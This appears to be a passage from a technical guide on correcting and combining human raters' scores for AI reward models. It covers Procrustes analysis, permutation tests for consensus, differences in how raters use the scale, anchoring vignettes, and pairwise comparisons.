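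The cereal example suggests another anchor, the ideal cereal. On the consensus map, C is 0.9 units from it, B is 4.3 and A is 5.1, so distance ranks the cereals without any overall scores. This works only if people share an ideal. Grice and Assad removed the "ideal self" from their student data because it was not the same object for every student. A developer could use a real response that everyone considers excellent, but ranking by distance from it would also penalise a better response.

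For a fixed rubric, the simplest remedy is to allow shifts and scaling but no rotation or reflection. Each column then keeps its label, and higher scores still mean better responses as long as the scaling factors are positive. This leaves Dev's scores uncorrected, but it prevents GPA from turning helpfulness scores into verbosity scores.

### Multiple factor analysis

Brigitte Escofier and Jérôme Pagès developed multiple factor analysis (MFA) in the 1980s for tables whose columns fall into groups. With human feedback, each group would be one rater's attributes. MFA divides each rater's scores by their standard deviation along that rater's main direction, places all the tables side by side and finds the principal axes of the combined table. Each axis is a weighted sum of every rater's attributes, so there is no need to rotate the tables or pad narrower ones with columns of zeros.

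MFA's division limits the influence of raters with a strong halo. Suppose one rater's two standardised attributes are uncorrelated and another's are identical to each other. Both tables have the same total variance, but the second rater's variance all lies in one direction and would dominate the first axis. MFA halves that variance, so each rater's main direction counts equally.

MFA also handles blends of attributes that are not rotations. If a rater's helpfulness score includes verbosity but their verbosity score doesn't include helpfulness, the combined analysis can use both columns as they are. But MFA's axes, like GPA's, are unlabeled, so a developer still has to relate them to overall scores or preferences. Like GPA, MFA can also reverse a dissenting rater's scores. With one attribute per rater, both methods use the leading eigenvector of the raters' correlation matrix, so MFA's first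 axis is GPA's consensus in different units.

### Learning how each judge reaches a verdict

LLM-Rubric skips the common map and predicts each judge's overall score directly. Hashemi and colleagues wrote eight questions about conversations with an AI assistant, covering matters such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and a ninth about overall satisfaction, with scores from 1 to 4. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers all nine by giving a probability to each possible answer. A small neural network then converts these probabilities, *x*, into predictions of how a particular judge would answer. Its first layer is

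$$z = \sigma\big((W + W^{k})\,[1; x]\big)$$

The weights *W* are the same for every judge, *W<sup>k</sup>* contains the adjustments for judge *k*, and σ is a nonlinear function. The later layers also combine shared and individual weights. Training starts with all nine questions and finishes with overall satisfaction alone.

The training data came from 24 professional annotators, who gave 741 sets of answers about 250 synthetic conversations on Microsoft's Azure software, or about 31 conversations each. For the main test, 13 of the annotators held 223 real conversations with the assistants and rated their own conversations. The table gives the results for overall satisfaction with these conversations. The error is the root mean squared difference from the annotator's score.

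| Method | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every conversation | 0.82 | – |
| Language model's own overall rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| LLM-Rubric without individual weights | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Adding the judge's real answers to the other eight questions: | | |
| – shared weights only | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| – shared weights, then a rescaling for each judge | 0.30 | 0.65 |
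| – individual weights | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Removing the individual weights hurt performance more than any other change to the network's design or training. The ranking of the versions is more reliable than the gaps between them, which are uncertain because the two measures, correlation and error, are inconsistent. Hashemi and colleagues say that LLM-Rubric explains about three-quarters of the variance in judges' scores, but a correlation of 0.35 can explain only 12%. If both measures covered the same pooled predictions, the error would be at least about 0.77.

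The last three rows are the closest to correcting human scores, since they start from people's own answers. The rescaling can be any rule that never reverses the order of predicted scores. It closed 87% of the gap in error between shared and individual weights, and half of the gap in correlation. Much of the difference between these judges therefore came from how they used the final scale, which a correction without rotation can address. The rest came from how they used the attributes to reach a verdict.

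Unlike GPA, LLM-Rubric does not need judges to have scored the same responses, because the language model's answers give every judge's scores a common starting point. Only three judges rated each synthetic conversation. LLM-Rubric also predicts satisfaction itself, so it does not have GPA's problem of a missing direction. And because it can predict all 24 judges' scores for any response, a developer can average over the same panel each time, so no response gets a lower score because it was assigned a harsh judge. Hashemi and colleagues suggest using this average as a reward for training language models, but they did not test it.

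No direct successor seems to have appeared, but *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studied AI judges that write their own rubrics, much as tasters do in free-choice profiling. Five language models typically produced five to eight criteria for each dataset and then scored responses by them. GPT-4o's scores on HelpSteer2 correlated at 0.82 between prompts with and without examples, but different models agreed less with one another. GPA could help show whether the models are scoring different qualities or dividing the same qualities into different criteria. The data would be easy to collect, because every model can score every response.

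## Testing whether the consensus is real

GPA always returns a consensus configuration because it averages whatever tables it is given, and the fitting makes even random scores appear to agree somewhat. A developer therefore needs to know how much agreement would arise by chance with the same numbers of raters, responses and attributes.

### How much agreement comes from chance

The usual measure is the consensus share, the percentage of the variation in the aligned scores that the consensus accounts for. With *K* raters and reflections allowed, this share cannot fall below 1/*K*. The minimum for two raters is therefore 50%, and alignment raises the share above that. The table gives approximate averages for two raters who score at random.

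| Responses | One attribute | Four attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 80% |
| 20 | 59% | 68% |
| 80 | 55% | 59% |

The share rises with the number of attributes, because GPA can rotate each table in more directions, and falls with the number of responses, because a table's single rotation must fit all the responses.

B. M. King and P. Arents studied the problem by simulation in 1991, and other researchers have published figures for chance agreement. In *A Note on Procrustean Fittings of Noisy Configurations*, Borg and Mair (2022) fitted pairs of random two-dimensional configurations to each other. The fitted coordinates correlated at 0.37 on average with 13 points and 0.19 with 50. They also warn against the congruence coefficient, which compares the distances between points. It stayed at about 0.81 for pure noise because distances are never negative, so any two sets of them look somewhat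 alike.

In *Statistical Evaluation of Measures of Fit in the Lingoes-Borg Procrustean Individual Differences*, Langeheine (1982) aligned groups of 4 to 24 random configurations, each with 5 to 30 points in two, three or four dimensions. The fit to the average fell as the number of configurations or points increased, though adding configurations beyond about 15 made little difference.

Langeheine then rechecked a published comparison of how four groups of people saw nine managerial skills. After alignment, the groups' maps correlated with the average map at 0.91, 0.66, 0.73 and 0.77. Only the first group exceeded 0.84, the level a random map reaches about one time in 20 with so few points and groups. The original researchers had relied on a looser method that also moved each point towards or away from the centre. It raised the correlations to between 0.92 and 0.96, but it also raised the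 chance threshold to 0.97, so no group passed.

### The permutation test

Published thresholds seldom match a developer's own data, so it is better to generate them from the data. I. N. Wakeling, M. M. Raats and H. J. H. MacFie introduced a way to do this in 1992:

1. Run GPA and record the consensus share.
2. Within each rater's table, shuffle the rows, so that each set of scores belongs to a randomly chosen response. Shuffle each rater's table separately.
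3. Run GPA again with the same settings and record the new share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffles whose share equals or exceeds the original. Add one to this count and to the number of shuffles, then divide the first by the second to get the p-value.

Shuffling whole rows preserves each rater's severity, spread and halo, and breaks only the link between raters. Grice and Assad ran 500 shuffles in the study of high-school students rating one another, and none reached the observed share of 45%. They warn that a share of 70% could arise by chance in other data, so the percentage means little without the test.

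Very small sets of responses cannot pass this test. In the example of two raters with swapped attributes, the four responses form a rectangle. Of the 24 ways to match one rater's rows to the other's, four fit perfectly, because a rectangle looks the same after certain flips and a half-turn. The p-value is therefore 4/24, or 0.17, even though the raters agree exactly. Grice and Assad report p < 0.001 for Joe and Mary's four cereals, but shuffling whole rows cannot produce a p-value below 1/24, or 0.04, with four items.

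The test software also needs checking. Herve's *Significance test for GPA* documents an R function that uses 999 shuffles by default. In the published source code, RVAideMemoire's *R/GPA.test.R*, the first shuffle overwrites the observed result, so the function leaves out the "add one" in the count. This makes the p-value 0.001 too low, and it can be zero.

A common variant is more misleading. *Qualitative Behavioural Assessment of emotionality in pigs* had observers describe pigs in their own terms, then used a t-test to compare their agreement with the mean of 100 shuffles. This tests only whether the observed agreement differs from the chance average. A result 0.35 standard deviations above that average would be significant at p < 0.001, even though about 36% of shuffles would exceed it.

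### What the test rejects

Xiong, Blot and colleagues (2008), in *Permutation tests for Generalized Procrustes Analysis*, object that the 1992 test has no explicit null hypothesis, so researchers disagree about what a "significant consensus" means. They propose choosing the null hypothesis first and using it to decide what to shuffle, as in a permutation version of analysis of variance. They give separate tests for differences between products, differences between assessors, and interactions, in which assessors differ about particular products. The tests assume only exchangeability, which means that the shuffled data must be as likely as the original if the null hypothesis is true.

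Feedback data can easily violate that assumption. Suppose the calibration set contains four responses to each of ten prompts, and five of the prompts are so hard that every response to them is poor. Raters will agree that those responses are worse, so a shuffle across all 40 will give a significant result even if raters never agree about which response to a given prompt is best. A reward model mostly has to compare responses to the same prompt, so the developer should subtract each rater's average for each prompt and shuffle only among responses to that prompt.

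A significant result also doesn't show that rotation was necessary, since raters who use every label the same way would pass easily. To test the rotation, the developer can estimate the transformations from half of the responses and apply them to the other half. If the raters agree no better on that second half than they do after shifts and scaling alone, the rotations probably fitted noise.

### How well GPA recovers a known configuration

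When raters do share a view, the next concern is how accurately GPA recovers it. Meyners and colleagues tested this by generating data from their model of tasters who confuse attributes:

$$X_k = \lambda_k\,(C + E_k)\,R_k + \mathbf{1}u_k^\top$$

Here *C* is the true configuration, *E<sub>k</sub>* is assessor *k*'s random error, and *R<sub>k</sub>*, λ<sub>k</sub> and *u<sub>k</sub>* are the assessor's rotation, scaling and shift.

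GPA has been compared with STATIS, a French method that avoids rotation. For each assessor *k*, STATIS takes the matrix of centred scores, *X<sub>k</sub>*, and calculates the table *X<sub>k</sub>X<sub>k</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>. This table has a row and column for each product and records how the products lie relative to one another. Rotating the assessor's scores does not change it. STATIS then averages the tables, giving more weight to assessors whose tables resemble the others', and reconstructs a configuration of the products from the average.

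Meyners and colleagues simulated panels of 3, 9 or 15 assessors. The variance of an assessor's errors was equal to that of the true scores for ordinary assessors, 1/25 of it for good ones and 25 times it for poor ones. In some runs, one or two assessors also confused two products. One true configuration came from a yoghurt study, one came from Gower's beef data, and a third consisted of random numbers. They counted a method as closer to the truth only if two different measures agreed. The table shows selected results, each from 1,000 runs.

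| True configuration | Assessors | GPA closer | STATIS closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoghurt | 3 ordinary | 928 | 16 |
| Yoghurt | 3 poor | 123 | 759 |
| Beef | 9 ordinary | 1,000 | 0 |
| Random | 9 good | 477 | 370 |
| Random | 9 good, one of whom confused two products | 12 | 922 |
| Random | 5 good, 4 poor | 0 | 993 |

GPA usually did better than STATIS on the two realistic configurations. STATIS did better on them only when nearly all the scores were noise, and in that case neither result is worth using. STATIS also did better on the random configuration, whose products varied about equally in every direction.

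Meyners and colleagues trace the difference to how each method handles error. GPA averages the scores themselves, so independent errors tend to cancel. STATIS averages products of scores, which include squared errors that are always positive and so don't cancel. Noise therefore adds a similar amount of variation in every direction, which distorts a configuration with few real dimensions more than one with many. Human feedback usually has few, because raters' scores for different attributes tend to rise and fall together. A calibration set designed to make attributes vary separately would have more, which would be a reason to try STATIS as well.

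Both methods recovered too many dimensions. For the yoghurt configuration, GPA's average had more dimensions than the true configuration in at least 88% of runs, and STATIS's did in at least 99%. A developer who regresses overall scores on every axis of the consensus, to avoid losing a minor axis that represents quality, will therefore include some axes that are only noise. *Randomisation test for the number of dimensions of the group average space* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2002) extends the permutation test to individual axes. The extended test correctly found no real axes in two simulated datasets and two real axes in a third. It can't show whether an axis concerns quality, so the developer should also check which axes improve predictions of overall scores for responses left out of the regression.

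Meyners and colleagues also tried GPA with STATIS's weights, and it beat ordinary GPA in more than half of the simulations. This only weakly supports using those weights on feedback, because every simulated assessor perceived the same true configuration, so any disagreement between them was error.

### A significant consensus can hide camps

Dijksterhuis and Gower call the term "consensus configuration", which Gower himself had introduced, "somewhat unfortunate". They prefer "group average", because the average may conceal a wide range of views. In their yoghurt panel, GPA's average accounted for 78% of the variation. But they also tried a method that looks for a two-dimensional projection of each assessor's configuration that matches everyone else's. The matching projections contained less than 8% of the variation, which suggested to them that the assessors shared little. This comparison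 somewhat understates the panel's agreement, because the second method favours small projections if they match closely.

The permutation test does not distinguish general agreement from agreement within one group. Suppose ten raters each score 20 responses once. Five raters' scores correlate at 0.8 with one another, and the other five score at random. The consensus share is at least 42%, compared with about 25% for ten random raters, so the test gives a significant result even though only half the panel agrees.

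For data with one attribute, Legendre, in *Species Associations*, first tests Kendall's *W*, then looks for groups of judges who agree, and finally tests each judge's contribution to the agreement within the group. The judges in that study are mite species, and each species' abundance is used to rank the sites. *W* has another advantage over GPA when two equal camps give opposite rankings. *W* is then zero, whereas GPA can reverse one camp's scores and produce a perfect consensus.

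### Reading the residuals

Gower's breakdown of the beef residuals by carcass can be extended to individual raters. Dijksterhuis and Gower tabulated their residuals with a row for each yoghurt and a column for each assessor. The average cell was 0.40, but assessor 6's residual for yoghurt 3 was 1.43. That assessor and that yoghurt also had the largest totals. In a feedback project, large residuals across a row point to an ambiguous response, while a single large cell points to one rater's unusual reading of the response. Grice and Assad used this breakdown to trace much of the disagreement about a student called Debbie to one rater, Eric, who saw her as immature and uptight.

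Totals for each rater can be seriously misleading if GPA has fitted scaling factors. Let *v* be the consensus share, *s<sub>k</sub>* the sum of squares of rater *k*'s table after scaling, and *s̄* the average of these sums. At the best scaling factors, the rater's total residual is

$$\text{residual}_k = v\,\bar{s} + (1-2v)\,s_k$$

GPA shrinks the tables of raters who agree poorly, giving them a small *s<sub>k</sub>*. These raters have the largest residuals, as expected, if the consensus share is above 50%. If it is below 50%, they have the smallest residuals, so ranking the raters by residual reverses the correct order.

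This appears to have happened in Grice and Assad's study, where the share was 45%. They concluded that Rhonda, who had the largest residual, deviated most from the consensus and that Claire, who had the smallest, agreed with it most. But when recalculated from their table, the similarity between Claire's ratings and the consensus is 0.53, the lowest of all 19 students, and Rhonda's is 0.72, the sixth highest.

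The same effect probably explains a result in *Outlier and group detection in sensory panels using hierarchical cluster analysis* (Dahl and Næs, 2003). Eight assessors had scored 60 sausages on eight attributes, and Dahl and Næs replaced one assessor's scores with random numbers. That assessor then had the lowest residual on the panel, at 0.94 of the highest. Dahl and Næs also point out that an outlier pulls the consensus towards itself before anyone calculates the residuals.

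Both problems have simple remedies. VSNi notes that the residuals measure only lack of fit if the analyst gives every table the same sum of squares beforehand instead of fitting scaling factors. The developer can deal with an outlier's pull by comparing each rater with a consensus of the others.

### Finding groups of raters

Dahl and Næs's solution is to compare raters in pairs, without a consensus. They align each pair separately and calculate the Procrustes distance, √(1 − φ²), where φ is ten Berge's similarity after the best alignment. A clustering program then joins the closest raters first and continues until all are in one group. Raters who join late and at a large distance differ from the rest.

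Clustering the assessors identified the random assessor in the sausage data with most ways of measuring the distance between groups. Dahl and Næs then created two camps by changing which of the two main differences between sausages mattered more to four of the assessors. Clustering separated the camps in nearly every version, but the GPA residuals did not reveal them. Single linkage, which measures the distance between groups by their closest members, worked in all these tests, and Dahl and Næs tentatively recommend it.

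They also applied it to ten assessors who had scored 60 samples of peas. Six of them formed a close group, and assessor 6 was far from everyone. Near-infrared measurements of the peas predicted the consensus of those six better than that of the full panel. This supports the idea that the six were more reliable, although the other four may have noticed something the measurements did not capture. Without such outside evidence, a cluster shows only that its members agree with each other.

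When raters share a rubric, Procrustes distance has the same weakness as GPA that allows reflections. Alignment raises the similarity between Ella's and Ana's tables from −0.2 to 0.91, so clustering by this distance would place the two raters close together. The developer should also cluster raters by the similarity of their unrotated tables.

### Signs of trouble and what to do

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
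|---|---|---|
| Shuffled scores often match the observed consensus share | Too few shared responses, or no shared view | Don't rotate; collect more shared responses or clarify the rubric |
| The result is significant only when shuffling across prompts | Raters agree about prompts, not responses | Add calibration responses of clearly different quality for each prompt |
| Rotation does not improve agreement on held-out responses | GPA fitted noise | Keep the shifts, drop the rotation |
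| One rater is far from everyone | Carelessness, or knowledge the others lack | Check that rater's scores for repeated responses; exclude only if they are inconsistent |
| Raters form two or more clusters | Different values, expertise or instructions | Ask members of each cluster to explain some scores; don't merge the clusters unless the cause is how they use the scale |
| One response has large residuals for most raters | The response or the rubric is ambiguous | Remove it from the calibration set, but keep the scores as a record of disagreement |

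## Deciding whether differences in spread should be removed

A rater whose scores all fall between 60 and 70 may have strong preferences but use little of the scale, or may see little difference between the responses. Standardisation widens the spread in both cases, and GPA's scaling factor usually does too. This corrects the scores in the first case but exaggerates the rater's preferences in the second.

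### Why the scores cannot tell

Suppose that rater *k* forms an opinion θ<sub>ki</sub> of response *i* and reports it as

$$x_{ki} = a_k + b_k\,\theta_{ki}$$

where *a<sub>k</sub>* is an offset and *b<sub>k</sub>* a factor. Doubling the factor and halving every opinion gives exactly the same scores. Scores from 60 to 70 could come from opinions between 0 and 100 with a factor of 0.1, or from opinions between 0 and 10 with a factor of 1. Collecting more scores doesn't help, because both versions fit every new score equally well.

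Having raters score the same responses rules out only one explanation for a narrow spread, that the rater happened to receive similar responses. GPA estimates its scaling factors by assuming that raters hold the same opinions apart from random error. If Chloe ranks responses in the same order as Ana but feels a fifth as strongly about them, GPA treats the whole difference as a difference in how they use the scale. The slopes that Raj estimated for PRISM's raters could also mix strength of opinion with scale use.

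In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) call this "the fundamental identification problem of scale use" and say that standardising each person's answers confuses scale use with real differences. Models of consumer choice have a similar problem. Davis, Burton and Kragt cite Hess and Rose's 2012 warning that differences in scale may be indistinguishable from differences in preference, even in a model that includes both.

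The correction assumes a linear relationship, which is tolerable but not exact. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found only mild departures from linearity in experiments on wellbeing questions. It then re-estimated more than 40,000 coefficients from economics papers and found that such departures mostly left their signs unchanged but made their relative sizes unreliable. A linear correction is therefore safer for deciding which response is better than for deciding how much better it is.

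### When Dijksterhuis and Gower would scale

GPA's best scaling factors cannot worsen the fit, because leaving every factor at 1 is always an option. Dijksterhuis and Gower therefore say that the improvement is "no valid reason for scaling automatically". If the configurations come from a form of multidimensional scaling that keeps only the order of the distances, their sizes are arbitrary, and Dijksterhuis and Gower would simply give them all the same sum of squares.

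Their condition for scaling, that a rater's narrow range should extend about equally to all attributes, gives developers a partial check. If a rater's scores are bunched for coherence but not for helpfulness, a general habit of compressing the scale can't be the whole explanation. Bunching on every attribute doesn't prove that the rater has this habit, since they may be lukewarm about everything. Developers can't use the check when raters gave only one overall score.

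Dijksterhuis and Gower draw one person's configuration entirely inside another's and conclude that the two are "clearly" using different portions of the scale. They do not address the possibility that the person with the smaller configuration saw smaller differences between the items, which would produce the same drawing. A wrong decision about whether to remove the difference in spread also affects rotation, because the best rotations depend on the scaling factors.

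### Equal say

Suppose Ana scores one response 40 points above another, while Chloe and a third rater, who each use a fifth of Ana's range, both score the second response 6 points higher. The first response wins by 40 points to 12 in the raw scores, but the second wins by 60 to 40 if the developer stretches the two narrow ranges fivefold. The choice of scaling decides whose opinion prevails. This fits the view in social-choice research, cited by *Hidden Consensus*, that combining preferences is a normative decision.

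The most developed case for equalising spread comes from philosophy. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) discuss how people who are unsure which moral theory is right can weigh the theories against each other. Each theory values options in its own units, much as raters do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for rescaling every theory to the same variance, because this gives equally credible theories equal influence. They think the argument is also relevant to comparisons between people.

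In one of their arguments, they measure a rater's influence by how far the scores lie from the nearest set of identical scores, because a rater who gives every response the same score has no effect on which response wins. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of responses, so raters who score the same responses have equal influence when their standard deviations are equal. The distance is 44.7 for Ana's four helpfulness scores and 8.9 for Chloe's.

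Other definitions of distance lead to other rules. If distance is the largest single difference, the rule is to equalise the range from lowest to highest score. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject that rule because it ignores everything between the extremes. One rater might give half of 20 responses 0 and half 100, while another gives one response 0, one 100 and the other 18 a score of 50. Their ranges are equal, but their standard deviations are 50 and 16, and the first rater would dominate most comparisons.

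Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' other argument comes from voting theory. It requires that giving a view slightly more weight should improve decisions by that view's own standards, and that the same extra weight should produce the same improvement for every view. They prove that only equal variance meets this requirement when improvement is measured in the rescaled units. If the measure is instead how often the extra weight changes a decision, the rule that meets it is one that equalises the average gap between two options. They therefore favour variance only tentatively.

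The main objection is that equal variance gives nearly indifferent raters as much influence as raters who care strongly. A rater who scores 100 responses at exactly 70 has no influence. If one of those scores becomes 71, standardisation turns it into 9.9, a very large score in that response's favour. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge a version of this objection, that a theory which considers the stakes low should be represented that way. They also note that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory.

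Raters are people, so fairness matters more here, but how much it matters depends on why they were hired. If they represent communities whose values the reward model should reflect, giving them equal influence is a reasonable aim. If they are contractors looking for mistakes, nobody owes them equal influence, and stretching the scores of a rater who noticed few differences makes the rewards less accurate. The case for equal influence is no evidence of why a rater's range is narrow. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether it bears on how strengths of preference actually compare.

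A developer who wants raters to have equal influence should equalise the spread of each rater's scores across all prompts together, not within each prompt. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this approach because it lets some decisions matter more than others. A rater may care a great deal about medical advice and hardly at all about limericks. Equalising within each prompt can also produce cycles. With two responses per prompt, it gives every rater who has a preference the same gap between scores, so the result is a majority vote, and majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such votes, like anonymous comparisons, do not record how much each rater cared.

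Raters who know the normalisation rule can exploit it by scoring most responses alike and giving distinct scores only to the few they care about. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any normalisation that avoids wasteful outcomes and gives no single party control is vulnerable to lying.

### Anchors

If strength of opinion should count, the developer needs information beyond the ordinary scores. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) obtained it in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did, although Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party. But 40%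 of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below a man in the vignettes who cannot vote and "suffers in silence". Placing each answer relative to the vignettes reversed the comparison.

King and colleagues also give a simple formula for continuous scales. If a rater gives a poor anchor *z*<sub>1</sub>, a good anchor *z*<sub>2</sub> and a new response *y*, the response's position is

$$\mu = \frac{y - z_1}{z_2 - z_1}$$

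Expressing each score as a fraction of the distance from the poor anchor to the good anchor cancels both the rater's offset and the rater's scale factor. For example, a rater's scores might run from 60 to 70. If that rater gave the anchors 60 and 70, the rescaled scores run from 0 to 1, so the rater is compressing the scale. If the rater gave the anchors 10 and 95, the rescaled scores run only from 0.59 to 0.71, so the responses did seem alike to the rater.

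The method assumes that each person rates vignettes and real cases by the same standard, and that everyone perceives a vignette the same way apart from random error. The first assumption is easier to accept for AI responses than for surveys, because the rater judges somebody else's text both times. The second is harder to accept, since it requires Chloe to see the same gap between the anchors as Ana does. The developer still has to assume that raters agree, but only about a few responses chosen to make agreement likely.

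Rating anchors takes extra time, and two anchors are rarely enough. If each score has a random error of 10 points and the true gap is 40, the measured gap is typically off by 14 points, or about a third. King and colleagues usually used five to seven vignettes. They also offer a statistical model that needs vignette answers from only some respondents, but it predicts scale use from characteristics such as age or country. This would not help much with individual raters, because Benjamin and colleagues found that demographics explained only 14% of the variation in people's factors.

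Benjamin and colleagues used 18 calibration questions with 3,358 online workers. Half were vignettes, and half were visual questions, such as how dark a circle looks, which leave people less room to imagine missing details. Even with this many questions, about half of the variation in the estimated individual factors was noise. But nearly 90% of the real variation persisted when people returned about seven weeks later, so a good calibration can be reused throughout a long project.

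Visual questions would be a poor substitute for AI responses. The spread of people's answers to them correlated at only 0.12 with the spread of their wellbeing answers. The correlation for the vignettes was 0.46, though it may be higher partly because people read their own lives into the vignettes.

Responses of known quality make better anchors where an answer is plainly right or wrong. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), AI judges scoring from 1 to 5 without seeing the correct answer gave right answers 3.91 on average and wrong ones 2.32. When they could see it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap more than doubled. A human rater who can't spot the error in a wrong answer will also give both anchors similar scores, just as a rater who uses a narrow part of the scale would. Developers should therefore show raters the correct answer when they score the anchors. Someone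 has to verify those answers, and for matters of taste there may be no responses of known quality.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict both the average and the spread of opinion about each response. Multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same number leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so preferences alone can't determine their scale. Fang and colleagues prove that adding anchors, which are labels showing whether a response passes a low and a high threshold of quality, is enough to determine both the averages and the spreads. However, their labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so the resulting scale doesn't come from human raters.

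### Repeated ratings and models of scale use

Dijksterhuis and Gower say that separating signal from noise ideally requires people to score the same objects more than once. Suppose Chloe's scores have a standard deviation of 4.5 and vary by 2 points when she rescores a response, while Ana's figures are 22 and 10. Both raters' scores vary about 2.2 times as much between responses as between repeats, so Chloe distinguishes the responses as well as Ana does. If Chloe's repeats varied by 4 points, most of the variation in her scores would be noise, and stretching her scores would amplify it.

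Reading the ratio as strength of opinion assumes that raters' judgements are equally unsteady and that compressing the scale shrinks errors along with opinions. The second assumption is doubtful. Benjamin and colleagues estimate errors of perception, which shrink with the scale, at about 7 points, and errors in reporting, which do not, at about 16. The larger figure includes people's habits on particular questions, which repeating a question would not reveal. Because reporting errors stay the same size, a person who compresses the scale will look more indifferent than they are. Inconsistency also varies by topic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that it was not a stable personal trait in PRISM or PluriHarms, so developers should repeat responses from every topic a rater covers.

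A statistical model of scale use needs no extra ratings. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, built one for customer surveys. As RDocumentation's *rscaleUsage* sets it out, person *k*'s unobserved answer to question *j* is

$$y_{kj} = \mu_j + \tau_k + \sigma_k z_{kj}$$

Here μ<sub>j</sub> is the question's average, τ<sub>k</sub> is the person's tendency to answer high or low, and σ<sub>k</sub> is the person's spread. The model converts *y<sub>kj</sub>* into a grade using cut-off points that are the same for everyone but need not be evenly spaced. In a customer satisfaction survey, the adjusted ratings were more closely related to actual purchases than the raw ones, which suggests that much of the variation removed came from how people used the scale.

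The model separates scale from opinion only by assuming that everyone's opinions, *z<sub>kj</sub>*, come from the same distribution. It therefore treats a person with lukewarm opinions as someone who uses a narrow range of the scale. RDocumentation also warns against using the model when each person answered only a few questions.

AI feedback poses a further problem because σ<sub>k</sub> does not multiply μ<sub>j</sub>. If responses differ widely in average quality, a rater with a small σ<sub>k</sub> stays close to the panel's averages. Chloe, whose scores stay near 60 while the averages vary, would get a large σ<sub>k</sub>. The developer would need a version that also scales the differences between responses, as Benjamin and colleagues' model does.

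### A rule for preparing feedback data

1. Decide whether each rater should have equal say. If so, standardise across all of a rater's work, provided raters scored comparable responses. The reason for a narrow range then doesn't matter.
2. If strength of opinion should count, have every rater score several anchors of clearly different quality. Stretch a rater's scores only if the anchors' scores are also close together and the range is narrow on every attribute. Base the factor on the anchors, not on the improvement in fit.
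3. If there are no anchors, calculate the average scores with and without equal spreads. If the responses come out in nearly the same order and only their order will be used, keep the original spreads.
4. If the order changes and new ratings are impossible, limit the correction. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that 95% of people's factors lie between 0.4 and 1.6 times the average, so scale use alone would rarely justify stretching anyone's scores more than 2.5 times. With that limit, Chloe's 66 for response 1, which is 6 points above her average, would become 75 instead of 90. The limit comes from wellbeing surveys, so a developer should replace it once anchors are available.

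## Using pairwise comparisons instead of corrected scores

A developer can avoid deciding how far to stretch each rater's scores by keeping only the order in which the rater placed two responses. Suppose again that rater *k* reports an opinion θ as a score *x* = *a<sub>k</sub>* + *b<sub>k</sub>*θ. The difference between the rater's scores for responses *i* and *j* is

$$x_{ki} - x_{kj} = b_k\,(\theta_{ki} - \theta_{kj})$$

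The offset cancels, and a positive *b<sub>k</sub>* cannot change the sign. The response the rater thinks is better therefore gets the higher score, however harsh the rater is and however narrow a range they use. This holds for any scoring rule that always gives a higher score to a response the rater thinks is better, so comparisons also remove the effect of uneven steps, which no linear correction can do. The rater must still apply the same standard to both responses, which is easier when they appear side by side than days apart.

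Per-rater standardisation changes only the offset and scale of the scores, so it doesn't change any preference label built from one rater's scores. GPA on one attribute doesn't change these labels either if the rater's scaling factor is positive and there is no reflection. Otherwise it reverses all of them. In the earlier panel of four, GPA would reverse all six of the dissenter's labels. GPA on a single attribute therefore cannot improve within-rater labels, but it can make them wrong.

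The corrections matter when the developer uses the scores in other ways:

| Use of the scores | Does severity matter? | Does spread matter? | Does rotation matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two responses one rater scored higher | No | No | Yes |
| The gap between one rater's two scores | No | Yes | Yes |
| Order of the averages, when all raters scored every response | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regression targets, or averages over different raters | Yes | Yes | Yes |

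Rotation matters in every row because it mixes attributes. Rotating Dev's table to fit Ana's reverses Dev's helpfulness labels for two pairs, responses 1 and 2 and responses 3 and 4, and keeps the other four labels. Asking Dev which response is more helpful would not have prevented the problem, because Dev would still use the same private meaning of "helpful". Asking which response is better overall avoids the word. Dev's answer would still depend on how much Dev values brevity, but the developer has no reason to correct that preference.

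### Strength of preference

A single choice does not record how large a difference the rater saw. The Bradley-Terry model can estimate this from how often people choose each response, but that takes many choices between the same or similar responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that a typical dataset has only half as many comparisons as responses, so each response appears once. The reward model therefore has to estimate the size of the difference from similar pairs.

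Sun and colleagues argue that the correct order is often enough. To pick the best of several candidate answers, a reward model only needs to rank them correctly, and any increasing transformation of the true reward does that. In reinforcement learning, however, errors in the size of a reward gap change the trained model even when the order is right. With the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, the ideal language model multiplies each response's original probability by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> and rescales the results to sum to 1, where *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.4.

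### Careful and careless raters in one fit

Raters still differ in how noisy their pairwise comparisons are, since some choose the better response almost every time and others nearly guess. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats all evaluators equally, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) observes, so it does not account for these differences.

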